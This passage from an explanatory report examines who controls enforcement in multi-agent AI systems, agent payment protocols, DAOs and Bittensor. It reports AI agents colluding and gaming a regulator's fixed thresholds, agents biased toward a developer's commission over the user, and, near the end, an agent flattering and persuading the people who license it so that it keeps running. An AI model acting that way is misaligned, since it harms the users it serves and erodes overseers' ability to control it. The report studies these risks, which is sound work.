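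Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without regulation, 44.4% when the prompt only banned collusion, and 5.6% with the regulator. The regulator relied partly on the same measures of specialisation and market concentration that the researchers used to grade collusion, so companies could have learned to avoid the measured signs while colluding in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

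This regulator requires less trust than C did as host, because a company could show that a fine broke the published rules. But the company could not block the fine the way A and B blocked crimes in the shared record. The companies must also trust whoever sets the thresholds and penalties. Here the researchers set them after pilot runs, and they leave how to change the rules safely to future work.

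In Ng and Shen's market, the mediator produced more reward, but the regulator spread it more evenly. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.068 with the regulator and 0.221 with the mediator.

### When a centre fails honestly

A central enforcer can also fail when nobody is cheating. Most tests of this involve teams of agents that share a task, such as writing code or searching websites. The agents don't transfer rewards to each other and have no reason to defect, so the tests measure how well a central agent catches errors, but not whether self-interested agents would keep cooperating if an enforcer failed.

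Some tests favour having a central agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each team produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talked to one another, and 23.7% in teams that passed work down a line. The agent at the top of a hierarchy could compare several answers and reject a bad one. But they introduced errors only in workers, such as coders or debaters, and never in the agent that gave the final answer.

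*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. These figures measure errors the agents made while working, not failed tasks. Centrally coordinated teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent at step-by-step planning.

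Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found the reverse when they corrupted, delayed or deleted messages instead of making an agent faulty. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams. "Flat" is misleading, because one agent still made the final decision. That agent received the worker's evidence by two routes, whereas the hierarchical supervisor received it by only one.

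The flat team's advantage almost disappeared when the fault struck before the two routes divided. When the same fault reached every route in a further test, the flat team failed in all 18 runs. This helps explain why the studies disagree about hierarchy. Huang and colleagues' central agents did well because they saw several answers, while Zhou and colleagues' supervisor did badly because it depended on a single message.

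Many of these faults also gave no warning. When a message was missing part of its content, 76.2% of the resulting failures produced no immediate sign of trouble. An enforcer that received an incomplete report could likewise punish the wrong agent with no immediate sign of the mistake.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of centrally run teams mainly to the collapse of the central agent, which plans and assigns the work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 1,702 records of agents' work in which coordination caused or worsened a failure. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, supervisor or similar step produced a bad decision, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error.

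A central enforcer can also notice a problem and fail to fix it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the central agent in one system kept a ledger that helped it detect faults in 41% of the failed runs studied, but it did not then respond effectively.

### Replacing one enforcer with five

A common remedy for honest failure is to have several enforcers judge each case and follow the majority. Suppose one enforcer gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong in the same case. If their errors are independent, the probability is

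10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The terms cover exactly three, four and five wrong verdicts.

If there is also a 2% chance of a fault that affects all five enforcers at once, such as a bug in software they share, the majority fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 2.1%. The shared fault accounts for about 95% of these failures, and adding more enforcers of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2%.

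The difference can determine whether an outside enforcer is worth having. In the earlier example based on Ferreira and Li's model, an outside enforcer produced more welfare than the best permanent manager only if it failed in less than about 0.5% of rounds. If every wrong verdict destroyed the output, five independent enforcers would meet that limit, but five with the shared fault would not.

AI judges may share more faults than this calculation assumes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. People also disagreed on many of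 the items, so the models might share fewer errors on clearer questions.

Kohli estimates that the nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges, and that five would provide as much as about 2.0. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes helped little.

The voting rule also affects which failures become more common. CoordX World required unanimous approval from the other organisations, so with three organisations an action needed two approvals. If each organisation's software were independently offline 5% of the time, 9.75% of valid actions would stall, compared with 5% under a single host with the same reliability. A five-member group that decides by majority would keep working with two members offline, but three corrupt members could approve a crime that a single honest organisation could block under the unanimous rule.

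Extra enforcers help most when each collects its own evidence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a second copy of corrupted evidence repeated the error, while collecting the evidence again from its source could correct it. Five enforcers that all read C's edited log would have agreed that Anchor was innocent.

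## Who controls the rules in deployed agent platforms and blockchains

In CoordX World, a single host ran the software, kept the log and judged every case. When a deployed agent buys something, several companies usually share this work. One develops the agent, another processes the payment, a bank or token issuer backs the money, and a marketplace decides which sellers the agent sees. Each can affect who gains from the trade.

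### Who controls an agent's payments

A payment protocol is a set of rules and message formats that lets an agent pay without a person entering card details. The main protocols come from companies that have a stake in the trade. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), a study of how agents' wallets sign payments, credits the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to Google, x402 to Coinbase, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol to OpenAI and Stripe.

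AP2 is a layer on top of existing ways to pay, including cards and blockchains. It uses a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the signature can come from the user's own credential or from a key that a trusted agent provider holds. In the second case, the user relies on the provider not to sign for purchases the user didn't want. AP2 doesn't change how card networks and banks process payments, so they still decide whether to refuse or reverse one, but the mandate gives them better evidence for settling a dispute.

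x402 works differently. An agent requests a paid resource, receives the price and signs an authorisation to transfer that amount. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, a third party called a facilitator then verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token that the company Circle redeems for dollars. The facilitator can't alter the amount or the recipient, because the agent's signature covers both. But it can refuse to submit the transfer, or wrongly tell the seller that the money has arrived.

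| | AP2 with a card | x402 with USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification | Google | Coinbase, which later gave it to the Linux Foundation |
| Who can refuse a payment | The seller, its processor, the card network or the issuing bank | The seller or the facilitator |
| Who can freeze money | The issuing bank | Circle, by blocking an address |
| Who can reverse a payment | The bank and the card network, under their dispute rules | Nobody directly, though the seller can send a refund |
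| Who sets the fees | Card networks, banks and processors | The facilitator and the blockchain |

Other protocols add an escrow, which holds the buyer's money until the work is done. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent commerce, describes one from Virtuals Protocol and another from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. An escrow protects the buyer from paying for nothing, but somebody has to decide whether the work is good enough to pay for.

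#### A neutral standard and a dominant operator

Coinbase gave x402 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In July 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation was operating with 40 members under "vendor-neutral governance". Its charter appears in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. Premier members pay $200,000 a year, and each appoints one person to the board. General members pay between $25,000 and $75,000 and share one seat, which the board fills from their nominees.

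At launch there were 18 General members and 17 Premier members, including Coinbase, Circle, Google, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. If every Premier member fills its seat, they have 17 of the 18 votes. No company can have more than one vote, so Coinbase doesn't control the board. The board manages the budget and can set up programs to certify that products follow the standard, but it has no power over technical decisions, which a separate charter covers.

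Control over x402 payments is concentrated, even though control of the standard is neutral. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. One facilitator submitted 63.5% of them. On another blockchain, Solana, the largest facilitator submitted 67.7%. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a security study, a seller's server relies on its facilitator to settle payments and hands over the resource on the facilitator's approval alone. If a server uses only one facilitator and that facilitator goes offline or refuses its payments, the server can't sell through x402 until it connects to another.

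Facilitators also decide who pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas. They usually pay it on the agent's behalf. Ling and colleagues put the total gas bill on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. That is more than twice the price of a service that charges a tenth of a cent per request. A facilitator that stopped paying for gas could therefore make the cheapest services unprofitable without any change to the standard.

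### Who decides what an agent sees

An agent can pay only the sellers it finds. Ling and colleagues describe Coinbase's catalogue, the CDP Bazaar, as the standard place for x402 sellers to register. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings for services that accepted payment on Base, but only 811 distinct recipients. Two sites that generate listings from templates accounted for 77% of the entries and had earned about $2,234 between them. With so much duplication, a listing alone does little for a seller, who depends on how the catalogue or the agent sorts the results.

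The company that builds the agent also has a say in this. In economics, an agent's principal is the person it acts for. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for other parties whose interests the agent serves, often without the user knowing. These may be the agent's developer, the platform it runs on, or advertisers.

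Suppose an agent is choosing between two hotels. After paying, the user would gain 30 from the first and 26 from the second, while the agent's developer would earn a commission of 2 from the first and 8 from the second. The agent picks the first if it counts only the user's gain, but it picks the second if it gives the commission more than two-thirds of the weight it gives the user's gain. At equal weight, for example, the totals are 32 and 34. By including the commission, the developer has changed the agent's objective without changing any payment rule. The user loses 4 but still gets a reasonable hotel, and a signed mandate would correctly show that the user authorised the booking.

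Users could protect themselves by building or customising their own agents, but Stocker and Lehr point out that this takes skills, data and computing power that most people lack. They expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI developers as agents do more of the browsing, which would strengthen the temptation. They also say agents could weaken platforms, because an agent can compare offers on several platforms and switch between them more easily than a person can, provided the platforms let it see their offers. The essay doesn't measure either effect.

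In Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, the MIT researcher Ramesh Raskar guesses that nine out of ten possible paths lead to agents under corporate control. His Project NANDA is developing open systems for identifying and finding agents, which would take some control over access away from platforms. Open directories would do less about shadow principals, because the bias can be in the agent itself.

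### The DAO and the people behind the ledger

Supporters of blockchains often argue that a smart contract removes central control, because the program carries out its own terms and no operator can interfere. The best-known test of this claim came in 2016 on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether. It involved The DAO, an investment fund that raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. The fund was one of the earliest decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups whose members vote with digital tokens and whose money moves according to a smart contract. The fund's terms said that the code took priority over any description of it.

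On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited the order of two steps in The DAO's code. When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the ether first and only then reduced the member's balance. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal after each payment, before the contract had updated the balance, so the contract could pay out the same balance repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, but The DAO's rules locked it in a second contract for about a month.

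Ethereum's developers used that month to write software that would transfer the ether to a refund contract. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% favored the change, though the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July, most miners, who at that time added new entries to the ledger, switched to the new software, which let investors get their ether back. A minority rejected the change and continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

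The DAO's code set the terms, checked withdrawals and moved the money, but the people who maintained the ledger it ran on could overrule it. Many of those who supported the refund would also have received part of it, because The DAO held roughly 14% of all ether.

No single party could have imposed this split, called a fork. Developers had to write the software, miners had to run it, and exchanges and users had to accept the result. Those who disagreed could keep using the old ledger. This is a stronger form of exit than leaving a marketplace because they kept their balances, though the value of those balances depended on how many others also stayed on the old ledger.

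Support for overruling a contract also varies from case to case. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed shared code behind many Parity wallets, locking up about 514,000 ether. The owners asked for a change to Ethereum that would restore their access, but didn't get it. The same power existed in both cases, but there was no written rule for when to use it.

A fork offers less protection to an agent that holds USDC. Each dollar in Circle's reserves can back a token on only one of the two ledgers, so Circle would have to choose which ledger's tokens to redeem. If agents copied the old ledger and Circle chose the other one, their USDC on the copy would be worthless.

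### How concentrated voting is in DAOs

Most DAOs let token holders delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals more closely. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations listed on Tally, a DAO voting website. In the 52 DAOs with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest together held 98%.

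Madhwal and colleagues also compared the largest delegate's votes with the quorum, the minimum support or turnout a proposal needs to count. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could make the comparison. That delegate can still lose a vote. A delegate with 42% of the votes loses if all the others vote against it, but if only half of the remaining votes are cast, opponents have at most 29% and the large delegate decides the result. The researchers stress that their figures don't show that any delegate has captured a DAO or coordinated with others.

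The number of delegates needed for a majority is more useful than the Gini index for judging whether one party can change a DAO's rules. The Gini index measures inequality and reaches 1 when one party has everything. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found a voting-power Gini of 0.99 in each of three large DAOs, but a majority of delegated votes required 16 delegates in Uniswap, 13 in Compound and only one in ENS. The Gini is high in all three partly because so many participants have almost no votes.

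Madhwal and colleagues distinguish voting from other sources of control over a DAO: who can put a proposal on the agenda, what delays or limits apply before it takes effect, who has emergency powers, and which outside services the DAO depends on. Even if votes are evenly spread, a small committee might be able to halt the DAO's contracts. That power makes it easier to stop an attack, but also to block a legitimate decision that the committee dislikes.

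The concentration fits Ferreira and Li's trilemma, and they report that successful DAOs often drift towards centralised management. But a snapshot of delegates can't show whether this happened here. Founders may instead have kept large holdings from the start, or most small holders may not think voting is worth the effort.

### Stake and scores in Bittensor

Bittensor comes closer to a working incentive layer for AI because it pays for the output of AI models according to scores. It is a blockchain network of markets called subnets, each for a different service, such as answering prompts or storing data. Each subnet's creator defines the task and the scoring rules. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it.

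A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of Bittensor's token, TAO, that it and its backers have locked up. The network turns the scores into payments in several steps:

1. The software collects each validator's scores for the miners.
2. It finds the median score for each miner, weighted by stake, and cuts back scores that lie too far from it.
3. It pays miners according to the adjusted scores.
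4. It pays validators more when their scores have stayed close to the weighted median.

Suppose three validators have stakes of 60, 25 and 15. The largest gives a miner a score of 0.2, and the other two give it 0.9. Since the largest has more than half the stake, the weighted median is 0.2. The system treats the other two scores as outliers, and the validators who gave them lose income even if the miner's work deserved 0.9. The rule protects the network from a dishonest minority, but a dishonest majority of stake can use it to punish honest scoring.

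*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined how stake was distributed among wallets in all 64 active subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of a subnet's stake and received a median of about 24% of its rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

Rewards followed stake more closely than they followed scores. The table gives the typical range of correlations within subnets, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

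| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance score and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that rewards are out of line with quality. However, the system is designed to pay validators partly for their stake, as well as for accurate judgement. The performance score is also an imperfect measure of quality because it comes from the validators, so if large validators favoured certain miners, those miners would look trustworthy in the data. The low figures for miners are more troubling than the high ones for validators, because miners are supposed to earn money by doing good work.

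Lui and Sun proposed capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile and found that this would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. They tested the cap on existing wallets, so the result doesn't show how owners would respond. An owner could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets unless the network checked who owned them. Both researchers work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

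Control over the objective was concentrated as well. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Bittensor then switched to a system in which stake throughout the network determines each subnet's value. The measurements end the day before the change, so they can't show whether it spread control more widely or gave large holders another way to exercise it.

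### What these measurements cannot show

Nobody assigned these systems to central or divided control at random, so differences between them may have other causes. In Bittensor, for example, older subnets had less concentrated stake. Their stake may have spread as they grew, or the most concentrated subnets may have closed early and dropped out of the data. Madhwal and colleagues found that larger token markets had more delegates and token holders. Broad membership might help a DAO grow, but success also attracts members. Even the 2025 change to Bittensor would be hard to evaluate, because it affected every subnet at once, leaving none for comparison.

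Wallet counts are also a poor measure of how many independent parties there are. Ling and colleagues found 129 addresses that submitted x402 payments on Base, which looked highly competitive by a standard measure of market concentration. But the addresses that ranked 4th to 12th each had between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments, a pattern the researchers attribute to one operator spreading its traffic evenly. On the paying side, it took 112 wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators once the researchers had grouped wallets with a common source of funds. Bittensor wallets and DAO delegates may have similar hidden links, in which case the real concentration is higher. The figures also don't show when a large validator or delegate represents thousands of small holders who are free to leave it.

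The x402 data also cast doubt on how much independent agents trade with each other. About 21% of the payments on Base were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues don't call all of these linked payments fake, because a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. Of the $44.1 million paid over 280 days, up to $20.3 million might have been genuine, but they could trace only $187,861 from payers outside any group linked to the seller to services in the catalogue.

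The blockchain doesn't record whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent controlled a payment. Most of the evidence on DAOs concerns organisations designed for human voters, and Bittensor's miners run AI models on behalf of people and companies that decide where to put their stake. These systems show what happens to voting power and stake when owners can buy and delegate them, but offer much less evidence on how AI agents would use that power themselves.

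### Proposals to divide control

#### Markets with equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that designers deliberately set up agent markets instead of letting them grow out of existing commerce. One suggestion, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, is to give each user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining currency to their own.

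Suppose two agents each have 100 credits to bid for their users, and the highest bidder for each item pays its bid. The first user values computing time at 70 credits and a dataset at 30, and the second values them at 40 and 60. If the agents bid these amounts, the first gets the computing time and has 30 credits left, while the second gets the dataset and has 40 left. Each user values their own item and leftover credits at 100 and the other's at 70, so neither wants to swap.

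Now suppose the second user has a less capable agent, which bids all 100 credits for the dataset. Its user is left with no credits and a dataset worth 60. The second user would value the first user's computing time and 30 credits at 70, so the result is no longer fair, even though both started with the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent would also need some other form of representation.

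The proposal is untested. It would divide purchasing power among users, but whoever ran the market would still make major decisions, including what to auction, how often to issue credits and whether people could exchange them for ordinary money. If users could buy credits freely, richer users would buy more and budgets would no longer be equal. Tomašev and colleagues want limits on this exchange, partly to stop a crash among agents from spreading to the wider economy, and someone would have to enforce those limits.

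#### Organisations whose members are agents

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes giving agents their own blockchain identities and wallets and letting them govern shared services through "Agentic DAOs". In one example, agents vote on prices and upgrades for a computing network, with votes weighted by the computing power they contribute, their reputation or the tokens they hold. Smart contracts hold payments until an agent proves it has done the work.

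Xu doesn't test the design. If existing DAOs are a guide, voting power based on tokens would become concentrated. Votes based on computing power would favour the owners of large data centres. Reputation is harder to buy directly, but x402's closed loops suggest that an owner could manufacture it by having its agents trade with one another.

Xu also raises the problem of how an agent can prove to a blockchain what it did in the physical world. A program can check a signature or a calculation, but not whether a drone delivered a parcel undamaged. Somebody has to report that, and the contract will pay out even if the report is false. The shared record in the CoordX World experiment avoided this problem because every action took place inside the software.

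The design also brings back some central powers as safeguards. Xu suggests emergency brakes that "designated safety entities" could use to halt an agent's transactions, and requiring several parties to approve large payments. These safeguards could contain an attack like the one on The DAO, but the organisation would need a rule for appointing and removing the entities that control the brakes.

#### Licences that affected people pay for

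Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would control an agent through the computing power it needs to run. At regular intervals, people whom the agent affects contribute a special currency either to authorise it or to stop it. The system calculates each side's support by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)²

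This formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each, for a total of 20, and one opponent gives 36. The supporters still win, because their score is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 36.

To start, the agent needs a minimum level of support and a sufficient lead over its opponents. It can continue with a smaller lead, which keeps it from repeatedly switching on and off. In an example where it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue, it starts with a lead of 64. If the opposition's score later rises to 75, the lead falls to 25 and the agent keeps running. At 85, the lead is only 15 and the agent has to stop. More support gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety limit that contributors can't change.

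The result is a signed licence that states how much computing the agent may use and when permission expires. Hardware in the chip checks the signature and stops the agent when the licence runs out. The hardware doesn't need to contact a server for each action, so a brief outage at the licensing body does no harm. A longer outage would stop every agent whose licence expired during it.

Chandra and colleagues prove that the decision follows this measure of support, assuming, among other things, that contributors know how much the agent's operation matters to one another. They haven't tested the mechanism with real people or agents. The mechanism also assumes that every contributor is a distinct, verified person. If the opponent in the example could pose as three people giving 12 each, its score would rise from 36 to 108, and it would defeat the five supporters without spending more.

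Several powers remain outside the vote. Independent evaluators set the safety limit, and an audit or court-like process decides whether the agent has caused harm. If it has, its operator loses a deposit, which goes only to harmed people who had contributed to stop the agent. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the most direct control, because the chip accepts any licence signed with that key, whether or not it reflects the vote. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among representatives or giving it to a regulator or another trusted party.

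They regard manipulation by the agent itself as the main unsolved problem. People judge an agent partly by its past behaviour, so it could behave well to gain support. It could also persuade and flatter the people who decide whether it runs. The payment formula makes broad popularity especially valuable. An agent with five supporters giving 4 each would quadruple its score, from 100 to 400, by persuading five more people to give the same amount.
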